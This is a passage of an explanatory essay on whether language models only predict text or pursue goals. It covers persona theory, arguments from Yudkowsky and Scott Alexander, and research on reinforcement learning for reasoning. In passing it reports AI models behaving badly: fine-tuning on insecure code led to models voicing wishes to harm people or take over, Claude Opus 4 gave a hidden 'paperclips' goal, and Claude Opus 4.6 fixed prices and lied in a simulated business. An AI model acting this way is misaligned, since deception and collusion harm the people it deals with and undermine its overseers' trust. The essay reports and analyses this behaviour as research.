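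### The assistant as a trained character

This view fits base models best. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well their account applies after reinforcement learning, and that the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. A chatbot presents much the same helpful assistant to every user. The RLHF Book, a textbook on training models with human feedback, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's 2023 summary that a simulator punished for playing bad characters ends up playing only one character, the assistant.

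nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, argues that this character was barely defined at first. Developers asked base models to predict the words of a helpful AI assistant when no such assistant existed, so the training text couldn't show how one behaves. The models' versions of the character were shaped partly by what people write about AI, and later models also learned from text about earlier ones. On this account, warnings about treacherous AI could help produce a treacherous assistant. The commenter evhub agreed with nearly all of the essay but doubted that discussing such future problems has a substantial effect.

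In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) cite an experiment in which Tice and colleagues increased the share of pretraining text that described AI systems behaving badly. The assistant they got after post-training behaved worse. More descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Such text can therefore shape the assistant character, though the experiment didn't measure how much ordinary online discussion does.

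Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turn the idea into a general account of chatbots. In their account, a model learns many characters in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines one of them. Each post-training example is evidence about what sort of character would have written it.

They use this to explain why models post-trained to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests also began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A person who quietly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so the training makes the assistant more like such a person. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the same examples no longer have this broad effect, because writing what one was asked to write isn't a sign of malice. This comparison is stronger evidence than the original result, since the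 code stays the same and only the request changes. But it doesn't prove that a character is involved, because the new prompts may just teach the model a narrower rule about what to do when someone requests insecure code.

Research on the networks themselves gives some further support. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern that strongly controls this broad misbehaviour and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents. A study of several open-weight models, described by Anthropic, linked assistant-like behaviour to another internal pattern. According to Marks and colleagues, the base versions of these models already have that pattern, and there it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can move a post-trained model away from it, after which the model behaves less like an assistant. Marks and colleagues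 warn that patterns inherited from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, so researchers could be missing whatever post-training has built from scratch.

Chatbots also write things that make much more sense coming from a character than from a program. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Anthropic says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it.

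When researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model finished the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded that goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, so the model probably gave a goal that suits a fictional AI. An answer obtained this way is poor evidence of what a model pursues.

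Some behaviour fits no character well. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was correct after all. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model tried to portray a coherent assistant and failed. This explanation risks counting every human-like reply as support for the theory and every strange one as a bug. However, they say that the theory would be challenged by text that serves some purpose other than portraying a character, as if a novelist had hidden a coded message in the numbers in the dialogue.

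The model may or may not have goals beyond those of the assistant it plays. A popular cartoon shows it as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, that wears a smiling mask and plays the assistant for its own reasons. On the opposite picture, the model is like an operating system on which the assistant runs, and it has no goals at all. When told to maximise profits in a simulated business, Claude Opus 4.6 colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. This behaviour fits both pictures, because a ruthless trader is a familiar character to imitate, and a monster with its own plans might also find it useful to follow the instruction.

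In April 2026 nostalgebraist wrote that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent, acknowledging that this was a subjective impression. If that is right, asking what the assistant wants will tell us less about newer models. But incoherent personas wouldn't show that there is a shoggoth with its own aims behind the mask. To show that, researchers would need to find an aim that the model keeps pursuing when they prompt it to play other characters, including one who wants the opposite.

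## The view that predicting text well requires reasoning about goals

Some opponents of the pachinko view accept that a base model learns only from next-token prediction, but they don't think we can infer much from this about what its network has to compute. A task with short rules can still take a lot of skill, as chess does. Much of the training text records what people did to get what they wanted, and a network that predicts such text well may have to infer what those people wanted and how they could get it.

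### Predicting a text and writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the best-known case for this view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He was answering the argument that models learn to imitate text written by people and so can't become more capable than those people. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, disputes the same argument.

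Yudkowsky replies that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a laboratory spends eight months testing whether a drug shrinks tumours in mice. The paper describes the mice, the dose and the schedule, then gives the result in a sentence that begins "Tumour volume fell by". The scientist writing the paper copies the next word from a spreadsheet. To predict that word, a model given only the description would have to work out how the mice responded, which the scientists couldn't do without running the experiment.

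Having to factor 8,633 to predict its prime factors was a mild case of this. Yudkowsky's more extreme example uses hash functions, which scramble text in a way that is practically impossible to reverse. A reader who sees a hash before the original text would have to reverse the hash to predict the text. He also compares a good predictor to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes, who has to know which mistakes that person would make but needn't be prone to them herself.

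These examples show that the training loss still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky went further and wrote that the task is harder than being an actual human. In the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the researcher Jan Kulveit called this comparison confused. He argued that brains also predict signals from the senses, and that predicting every signal from the retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. The two tasks can be compared only at a given level of performance, and which is harder depends on that level. Yudkowsky replied that he agreed about the abstract comparison and had meant only to deny that human ability is a ceiling, a claim that Kulveit's objection does not refute.

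### The last line of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave an example that, unlike the mice and the hashes, involves people's goals. In a conversation with Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he imagined a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone to name the criminal, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that a model which gets better at such predictions understands the text better.

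Huang said that naming the murderer takes reasoning about the characters and their intentions. Sutskever was more cautious, answering that reasoning isn't a well-defined concept, that GPT-4 was still weaker at it than at some other things, and that asking a model to think out loud helps a great deal.

A model can predict the culprit's name without solving the case. With eight suspects and no other information, it can give each a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 2.08. If it has learned that authors like to surprise their readers, it might give 0.4 to the quiet doctor whom nobody suspects, and its loss is 0.92 if the doctor is guilty. If the novel is famous, the training text probably includes reviews that give away the ending. A fairer test would use an unpublished novel in two versions, with one clue changed so that a different suspect must be guilty.

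Adam Newgas uses the same kind of ending in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, but says that language models can't predict it, though he reports no test of this. He uses the example only to show what kind of ability training pushes models towards.

### Does the training objective describe the thought?

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026), Scott Alexander says that people who call a model "just a next-token predictor" confuse the process that shaped the model with the thinking it does. His argument doesn't depend on how hard it is to predict text.

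Alexander starts with evolution, which shaped human brains by favouring whatever helped people survive and reproduce. The genome is too small to hold everything a person needs to know, such as the words of their native language, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. He says the most powerful way they learn is predictive coding, in which the brain keeps predicting what it will sense next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Yet a person doing a sum is thinking about steps such as carrying the one, not about reproduction or their next sensation.

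Alexander applies this to AI, with AI companies in place of evolution and next-token prediction in place of predictive coding. Training a network to predict tokens doesn't mean that it works by looking up which token tends to follow which, just as predictive coding doesn't mean that people do arithmetic by predicting sensations.

Alexander's evidence is an Anthropic study of how Claude, a post-trained model, predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. A separate internal feature for every possible count would take about a hundred dimensions, and a single feature that grows with the count would be too imprecise. The network instead places the counts along a helix in six dimensions and compares them by rotating such curves, so it uses a kind of geometry to predict the next token. Because the skill is counting, the study supports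 his point about thought but provides no evidence about goals.

Alexander calls predictive coding a "very close (not exact)" analogue of next-token training. The comparison works fairly well for knowledge, since a system that knows something about tigers or grammar can better predict a tiger's pounce or the end of a sentence. But neuroscientists disagree about how much of the brain's learning predictive coding explains. Alexander also says his account of children learning addition by predicting their teacher's next word is oversimplified.

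The analogy is weaker for goals. Hunger and pain come from evolution, not from learning to predict the senses, and they give a baby something to pursue before it has learned much. Nothing in pretraining obviously corresponds to this. In Alexander's scheme, the companies would have to supply it, and their main chance to do so is in post-training.

People can also change what they are about to sense. Someone who expects to be warm in ten minutes can make that true by lighting a fire, and some versions of the theory treat action as another way to reduce prediction error. A network in pretraining can't change the next token, because the text already exists. So the comparison with brains is a better argument that prediction can produce thinking than that it can produce wanting.

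Yudkowsky and Alexander also disagree about what kind of thinking to expect from models. Yudkowsky argues that a model's task differs from a human's, so it would be surprising if the model solved it by thinking as humans do. Alexander expects both models and humans to use ordinary reasoning, with strange mechanisms underneath.

### One stage of training or the finished product

The journalist Kelsey Piper makes the simpler complaint that "next-token predictor" describes one stage of a chatbot's training and misleads people about the result. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), she asked GPT-2, a base model, who was president in 1880. It continued her sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, it continued that text too, with a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and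 her letters. Current chatbots answer the question and attempt the verse because of their post-training.

Some of this contrast comes from GPT-2 being very weak, as Piper acknowledges. A larger base model will often answer a question if the prompt looks like a quiz with the earlier answers filled in. She also points out that chatbots can write highly unlikely text on request, and asks how they could do so if they only produced the most likely token. A defender of the pachinko view can easily reply that a bizarre sentence is the likely continuation of a request for one.

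A commenter on the article replied that language models are next-token predictors at every stage. Fine-tuning and hidden prompts each shift the distribution, but almost all the information in the model comes from the base model. Alexander reports the same objection from Piper's readers, who see the later stages as extra layers on a machine that basically runs on prediction.

The commenter is right that a post-trained model still outputs probabilities for the next token and that the software still draws from them. But a prediction has to be about something. If a base model gives "and" a probability of 0.3, we can compare this with how often "and" comes next in similar human text. Once reinforcement learning has moved the probabilities towards high-scoring outputs, they are no longer supposed to match any body of text, so "predictor" describes only the format of the model's output.

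The claim about information may be mostly true, at least of earlier chatbots. Sutskever said in 2023 that post-training, the second stage of training, didn't teach the network new knowledge and only communicated what its developers wanted it to be. However, giving a system a goal can take very little information. If a programmer reverses one sign in a chess program's scoring rule, the program will use all its tactical skill to try to lose. Showing that post-training adds little information therefore doesn't show that it leaves the model without goals.

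### How much training rewards a hard prediction

Even if a perfect predictor would have to reason about what people want, real models are far from perfect and may make most of their predictions in another way. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that we have no reason to think these architectures could get anywhere near perfect prediction with a realistic size and amount of data. Others replied, correctly, that Yudkowsky had never claimed they would. But to conclude that existing models reason about goals, one does need a claim about what training achieves in practice.

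Consider a passage of 1,000 tokens that ends with the murderer's name. Suppose the network at first gives the name a probability of 0.7%, which is a loss of 5. It then learns to follow the clues and gives the name a probability of 37%, which is a loss of 1. This is a big improvement in detective work, but it lowers the total loss on the passage by only 4:

change in average loss = (5 − 1) / 1,000 = 0.004

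The network could get the same benefit by raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by 0.4% of its value, for example from 0.500 to 0.502. Getting slightly better at predicting commas and common phrases might be enough.

A comparison with people suggests that most of the average loss comes from such things. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports that people were consistently worse at the task than Fairseq-125M, a 12-layer base model about as good as GPT-1. They picked the right token less often and did worse on a measure based on the average loss. Yet any of those people could follow the plot of a novel much better than a model of that size. A low average loss by itself is therefore poor evidence of reasoning.

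The calculation doesn't rule out networks learning the harder skill. During training, a token that the network gave a low probability changes the weights more than one it predicted well. Once the network has learned the easier patterns, hard tokens also make up more of the loss it can still reduce. Understanding motives also helps it predict text before the last page, such as what the nephew says when somebody mentions the will, or who leaves the room when the inspector arrives. If this understanding lowers the loss by 0.5 on 50 of the 1,000 tokens, the average falls by 0.025, about six times as much as it did from solving the murder.

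The incentive is thus stronger when more of the text depends on people's aims and no simpler rule predicts it about as well. Researchers have found signs of planning inside trained models, but they have also built tasks on which shortcuts prevent a network from learning to plan. We can't tell from the loss alone whether a network learned to plan or learned a shortcut in a particular case.

### Knowing what someone wants

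A network could reason about goals without having any, because the goals could belong to the people it is predicting. Newgas compares a language model to a spy who has to drive around a foreign city without attracting attention. Copying common manoeuvres isn't enough, since real drivers rarely turn into a dead end unless their journey starts or finishes there. To look convincing, the spy should pick a distant town, plan a route and take the turns it requires, even though they have no wish to visit the town.

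The same could happen inside a model that predicts chess games. To predict a grandmaster's next move, it might have to search for strong moves, much as a chess program does. If the text before the game mentions that one player has taken a bribe, the model might search for a plausible way for that player to lose. Whether it aimed to win would depend on whose moves it was predicting, just as the unit that tracked the mood of Amazon reviews changed with the text.

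The spy wants to avoid arrest. The closest equivalent for a language model would be wanting its predictions to come true. Proponents of the simulator view point out that training doesn't reward a model for steering towards easy text. A small example, adapted from a comment on the LessWrong post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, shows how much training would penalise a model for doing so.

Suppose half of the training texts are "A A". The other half begin with "B", followed by "C", "D", "E" or "F" with equal probability. Texts that begin with "A" are easier to finish, so a network whose goal was to make its predictions easier would favor them. Compare two networks that both predict the second letter as well as possible. One gives "A" its true probability of 0.5 as the first letter, and the other gives it 0.99.

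| Probability given to "A" as first letter | Average loss, first letter | Average loss, second letter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| 0.99 | 2.31 | 0.69 | 3.00 |

The second network gains nothing on the second letter, because half of the training texts begin with "B" whatever it predicts. If it wrote its own texts, 99% of them would be the easy kind, but the training loss doesn't include those. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded more generally that text written to manipulate people and take over the world would be a prediction error, since none of the sources would have produced it.

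The argument fails if the model's output can affect the data or the choice of model. Training data now includes text written by earlier models, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* concedes that it isn't clear what follows from this. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) points out that if developers keep whichever version of a model made the fewest errors after release, they favour versions that steer the world towards their own predictions, even if nobody intended it.

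Forecasts can also make themselves true. If a trusted model predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails, whereas it survives if the model predicts that it is safe. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the model makes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even a purely predictive AI could in effect be free to choose among such self-fulfilling forecasts.

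Alexander's argument is also a problem for the view that a pure predictor can't have goals. He gives the example of a monk who takes a vow of celibacy using a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction. If training doesn't determine what a system thinks about, it doesn't strictly determine what the system wants either, so a network could end up with an aim that next-token prediction never rewarded. But without that reward, the most obvious reason to expect such an aim is missing, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims to have found one.

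Some safety researchers want to build a system called Scientist AI, in which a predictor estimates the consequences of possible actions and a separate scaffold receives the goal and makes the plans. The developers would present the training data as observations about who said what and in which context, so that the predictor can assess people's goals without adopting them. They would never use the effects of its predictions after release as a training signal. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with current frontier models, whose training rewards them for the effects of what they write.

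## The view that reinforcement learning replaces prediction with goal pursuit

A third rival view is that the dispute over prediction is partly out of date, because current models are trained to continue text and also, through reinforcement learning, to succeed at tasks.

Garrin McGoldrick argued for this view in a September 2026 blog post, *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, which Downes (2026) discusses in a commentary of the same title. Piper complains that the label describes only one stage of training, and McGoldrick explains what the later stage does instead. He compares two chess programs. One outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move most likely to win, and it learned partly from games it played itself. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it "would be strange" to call the second program a next-move predictor,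 and he thinks current language models resemble that program.

The program that predicts grandmasters' moves and the program that tries to win differ most where grandmasters make mistakes. If most grandmasters would take a pawn but taking it loses the game, the first program should take it and the second should not.

Several Hacker News readers objected, as Piper's commenter did, that the finished model still outputs probabilities for the next token. One compared training to tuning an engine, which doesn't turn a piston into a digital watch. McGoldrick concedes that a finished model's output looks like prediction, but his claim is about what training rewards.

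A better objection is that the winning program also predicts, since it has to estimate where each move leads. It does, but it uses those estimates to choose a move. A football coach likewise predicts how each play would turn out, but we wouldn't describe the coach as only a predictor of plays. Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes is close to what "goal-directed" means here, so the objection supports most of McGoldrick's position.

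Another reader pointed out that the grandmaster-predicting program could also count as maximising a reward for matching grandmasters. So maximising a reward isn't enough to distinguish goal pursuit from prediction. The distinction depends on whether the reward is based on a record of what people did or on how the game ends.

One commenter argued, without relying on chess, that reinforcement learning gives a model an incentive to steer its text. In pretraining, the model doesn't choose the earlier tokens in its context, which is why supporters of the simulator view thought it had no such incentive. In reinforcement learning, the model generates those tokens itself, and its reward depends on them.

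### Training on attempts that a computer can check

Most reasoning models learn from tasks whose answers a computer can check, a method researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives checkable answers as one reason reinforcement learning became central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

Suppose the task is a competition problem whose answer is 73. The model writes eight attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. A checking program gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that ends in 73 and 0 to the others. The training algorithm then compares the attempts with one another. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the de facto standard, each attempt gets a number called its advantage:

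advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. The adjusted model then writes new attempts, and the process repeats. If all eight attempts are wrong, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem.

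The two training objectives look like this, where E stands for an average:

Next-token training: minimise E[−log p(x)], for texts x in the training data

Reinforcement learning: maximise E[r(y)], for texts y that the model itself writes

The next-token loss on a text x, −log p(x), is the sum of the losses at each token, so training compares the model's prediction with the recorded token at every position. The reinforcement-learning objective contains no correct next token. A solution by algebra and a solution by listing cases earn the same reward if both end in the same answer. The reward also applies to the whole attempt rather than to individual lines, so if a correct attempt contains a blunder, the algorithm makes the blunder more likely too. Over many attempts, the blunder becomes less likely only if it tends to lead to wrong answers.

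The two training objectives also have different optimal models. A perfect next-token predictor reproduces the variety of its training text, including common mistakes. Under reinforcement learning, a model can get the highest possible reward by always writing the same correct solution.

A critic can fairly say that the update resembles next-token training, since the algorithm makes the tokens of a text more or less likely. But which texts become more likely depends on the results. If the checking program rewarded 74 instead, the same procedure would teach the model to answer 74.

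### The same distribution, reweighted

The best reply available to the pachinko view is mathematical. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. Let p₀ be the starting model's distribution over whole answers and p the new one. The usual penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p(x)/p₀(x)) over answers drawn from p. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. Training then tries to maximise

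E[r(x)] − β E[log(p(x)/p₀(x))]

Putting the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β E[log(p(x) / (p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)))]

The expression p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all answers, so we divide it by its total, Z, to get a proper distribution p\*. What training maximises is then β log Z minus β times the divergence between p and p\*. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore p\* itself:

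p\*(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.2. Since exp(1/0.2) is about 148, the weight of the correct answers rises from 0.01 to 1.48, and the weight of the wrong answers stays at 0.99. The new chance of success is 1.48/(1.48 + 0.99), or about 0.60.

| Chance of success before | After, with β = 0.2 | After, with β = 0.1 |
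|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.9996 |

The relative odds of the correct answers don't change. If the old model was three times as likely to solve the problem by algebra as by listing cases, so is the new one. We could get the same distribution without training by drawing answers from the old model, keeping every correct one, and keeping each wrong one with a probability of exp(−5), or about 0.7%. This takes about 60 draws for each answer we keep. A supporter of the pachinko view can say that training has moved the pins so that 60 balls in 100 now reach a winning pocket instead of one, but that the machine still isn't trying to win.

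The mathematics is right, but it rules out very little. Any distribution fits the formula for some choice of r, as long as it gives no probability to answers that p₀ makes impossible. The earlier chess program, which scores its moves and then draws one at random, can follow the formula exactly if p₀ makes all legal moves equally likely and r is the chance of winning. Yet that program compares outcomes before every draw. A system can therefore be a reweighted version of something whether or not it has a goal.

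The filtering procedure also has a checking program that selects answers. A trained model has no such program when it is given a new problem, so its weights have to do the selecting. They could rely on habits that usually worked in training, such as trying small numbers first. Or they could compute which continuation is likely to lead to a correct answer, and choose a different one if the problem changes. Training rewards both methods equally on problems where both work. Only the second would be goal-directed in the sense used here, and training would have produced it, too, by moving the pins, since a network can store what it learns only in its weights.

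A model's written reasoning may not reveal which of these it does. In *Reasoning Through Chess*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a language model to predict the best move directly and then applied reinforcement learning. This gave the strongest play, but the reinforcement learning produced reasoning inconsistent with the moves the model chose.

### Success in one attempt and in 256

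If reinforcement learning only reweights what a model can already do, it should make the model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will usually fail at pass@1 but has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 independent attempts.

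For mathematics, they compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning and no other post-training. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 2,000 problems and also tested it on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
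|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model does much better than the base model with one attempt per problem, but slightly worse with 256. Most of the gain after step 150 of training appears only on the training problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, a 7B base model solved 23 at least once. Its reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, a model already post-trained to follow instructions solved one new problem after reinforcement learning but failed on four it had solved before.

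Imitation did extend the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model whether each had one attempt at a problem or many. This kind of training normally uses the next-token loss, so in these experiments, learning to predict a better reasoner's text added more solvable problems than rewarding success did.

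The formula doesn't predict the loss of solvable problems. It implies that a problem's chance of success can only rise or stay the same, so success in 256 attempts should never fall. Actual training differs from the formula because it learns from a limited number of attempts and uses the same weights for every problem. Yue and colleagues also left the penalty out of their main runs. When they added a small one, success in one attempt hardly changed but success in 128 attempts fell considerably, although one might expect staying close to the base model to preserve the range of problems it can solve.

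### Were the correct solutions already there?

If one correct answer in hundreds of attempts counts as solving a problem, lucky guesses can count too. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. To check for this, Yue and colleagues removed problems that the base model seemed able to guess and got a similar result on the remaining 18. They also read the reasoning behind rare successes on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found that the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved.

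One of the solutions they print as correct shows how hard such checks are. Qwen2.5-7B had to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It first got a negative number of people, rejected this as impossible and tried again. Its third approach gave 73, the right answer. The final equation was right, but the model added the four ownership totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and added 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors of 100 cancelled out. The example shows that a base model can detect and correct its own mistakes, which people often credit to reinforcement learning, but also that it can reach a right answer through unsound reasoning.

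Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object mainly that Yue and colleagues count lucky answers as successes. When they counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, a reinforcement-trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. They also prove that, if sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does, GRPO on average favours sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer.

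Wen and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to mark the reasoning in their tests. They checked its reliability by hand, but a reasoning model may still give higher marks to solutions in its own style. Yue and colleagues also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing explains less because a solution has to pass a set of tests. Wen and colleagues point to other researchers who found a lasting advantage for a reinforcement-trained model on newer coding problems. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from the groups' different choices of models and problems.

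Whether a solution was "already there" is also a matter of degree. A language model gives every possible text some positive probability, so strictly speaking reinforcement learning can never add a solution that the model had no chance of producing. The same is true of AlphaZero, which started from random play. If a random player has about 30 legal moves each turn, its chance of playing one particular sequence of 40 moves is about 1 in 10⁵⁹. Training made strong sequences routine, and it would be odd to describe this as becoming more reliable at something AlphaZero could already do. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would also succeed eventually. Their argument relies on the base models succeeding within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is a reasonable but not sharp threshold.

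### Better answers without a reward

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the benefit of reinforcement learning without training the model or checking whether its answers were right. They raised the base model's probability for each whole text to the fourth power and rescaled, so that a text twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This is the formula above with the model's own log probability as the reward and β = ⅓.

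Lowering the temperature has a different effect because it sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single text with probability 0.4, and another leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. This example uses squares instead of fourth powers to keep the numbers simple. Squaring corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, at which the program compares 0.4² with 0.6² and chooses the second opening 69% of the time. The method instead squares the probability of each whole text an opening can lead to, so it compares 0.4² with 3 × 0.2² and chooses the first opening 57% of the time.

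Calculating this exactly would mean going through every possible text. Karan and Du's program instead writes a passage, goes back to a random point, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version by comparing probabilities. The ordinary sampling loop can't revise earlier words in this way. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored as follows:

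| Method | Share solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.496 |
| Low temperature | 0.690 |
| Sharpening whole texts | 0.748 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 0.785 |

Low temperature alone gave about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and sharpening whole texts gave 87% of it. Sharpening whole texts also solved more problems than the reinforcement-trained model when both had several attempts. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, it scored 0.573 in one attempt, compared with 0.537 for the reinforcement-trained model, whose reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. It needed nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

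This is the best experimental support for the pachinko view's account of reasoning models. If the base model's own confidence can replace the reward, information about which answers succeeded adds little. Faster samplers have since reproduced the effect. *Power-SMC* (2026) matched or beat a version of the slower method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. The tests included MATH500 and HumanEval.

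*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the effect didn't carry over to harder problems. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, reinforcement learning with no other post-training raised the base model Qwen3-4B-Base's success rate in one attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. Sharpening brought no consistent gain on AIME, either for this model or for a larger one. On MATH-500, sharpening raised the smaller model's score only from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%.

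The sampler may be partly responsible. It only approximates the sharpened distribution, and on AIME it nearly doubled the share of answers that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%. But repetitive text can also be very likely, so selecting for likelihood alone doesn't discourage it the way a reward for correct answers does.

### A few tokens in a hundred

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They had the base model generate answers, but whenever its most likely next token differed from the reinforcement-trained model's, they inserted the trained model's token. They did this at about 4% of positions. Success rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from reinforcement learning. The answers also became nearly twice as long as the base model's.

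The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no other help, raised its success rate to 13.2%, a rise equal to 35% of the gain from training. That looks much more like putting the base model in the right part of its distribution than like giving it a goal.

The later insertions contributed more. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening but inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, the success rate was only 14.7%. So the trained model's particular choices mattered, beyond the benefit of not choosing at random. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, which suggests that some of the range lost in training can be recovered.

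A critic of McGoldrick can point out that the base model wrote 96% of the tokens. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can change where the text ends up while leaving most token choices alone. It doesn't show that everything the trained model had learned would fit into the other 4% of the text, because that model had to run at every step to find where the two models disagreed.

### Combining skills

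Researchers have also tested for new abilities by training models on separate skills and then giving them problems that require combining those skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained with reinforcement learning often exceeded 69% accuracy on the individual skills but almost always failed when they had to combine them. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

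Other experiments had better results. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, their model could handle more numbers than it had in training and build expressions with shapes that weren't in its training. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs solved 69.4% of three-part chains, while a model trained by reinforcement learning without them solved 40.3%.

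*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests why the results differ. Its models learned first from worked examples, then through reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on these chains when the worked examples included two-problem chains, but not at all when they included only single problems, even though the models had all the separate skills. The paper notes that this result conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills they already had, so worked examples may not always be necessary.

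This dependence is unsurprising given how the algorithm learns. If a model's chance of solving a long chain is 0.0001, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts will contain a success, and the model learns nothing about the chain from the other groups. Practice on shorter chains can raise that chance until successes are common enough to learn from. A model that couldn't realistically solve a problem at the start might solve it after several rounds, even though each round only reweighted what the previous model could do.

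None of this determines whether the training gives a model a goal. The chess program with the reversed scoring rule got a new aim without any new ability, so McGoldrick could be right about goals even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right about abilities. The results about the few changed tokens bear on goals more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the trained model's later choices with fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait", but these rules didn't reproduce the benefit. This suggests that the choices depend on the problem, though not that the model makes them because of the answers they lead to. To test that, an experimenter could find a point where the trained model chooses differently from its base model, change the problem so that this choice leads to a wrong answer, and see whether the trained model still makes it.

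## Whether models plan ahead before they write

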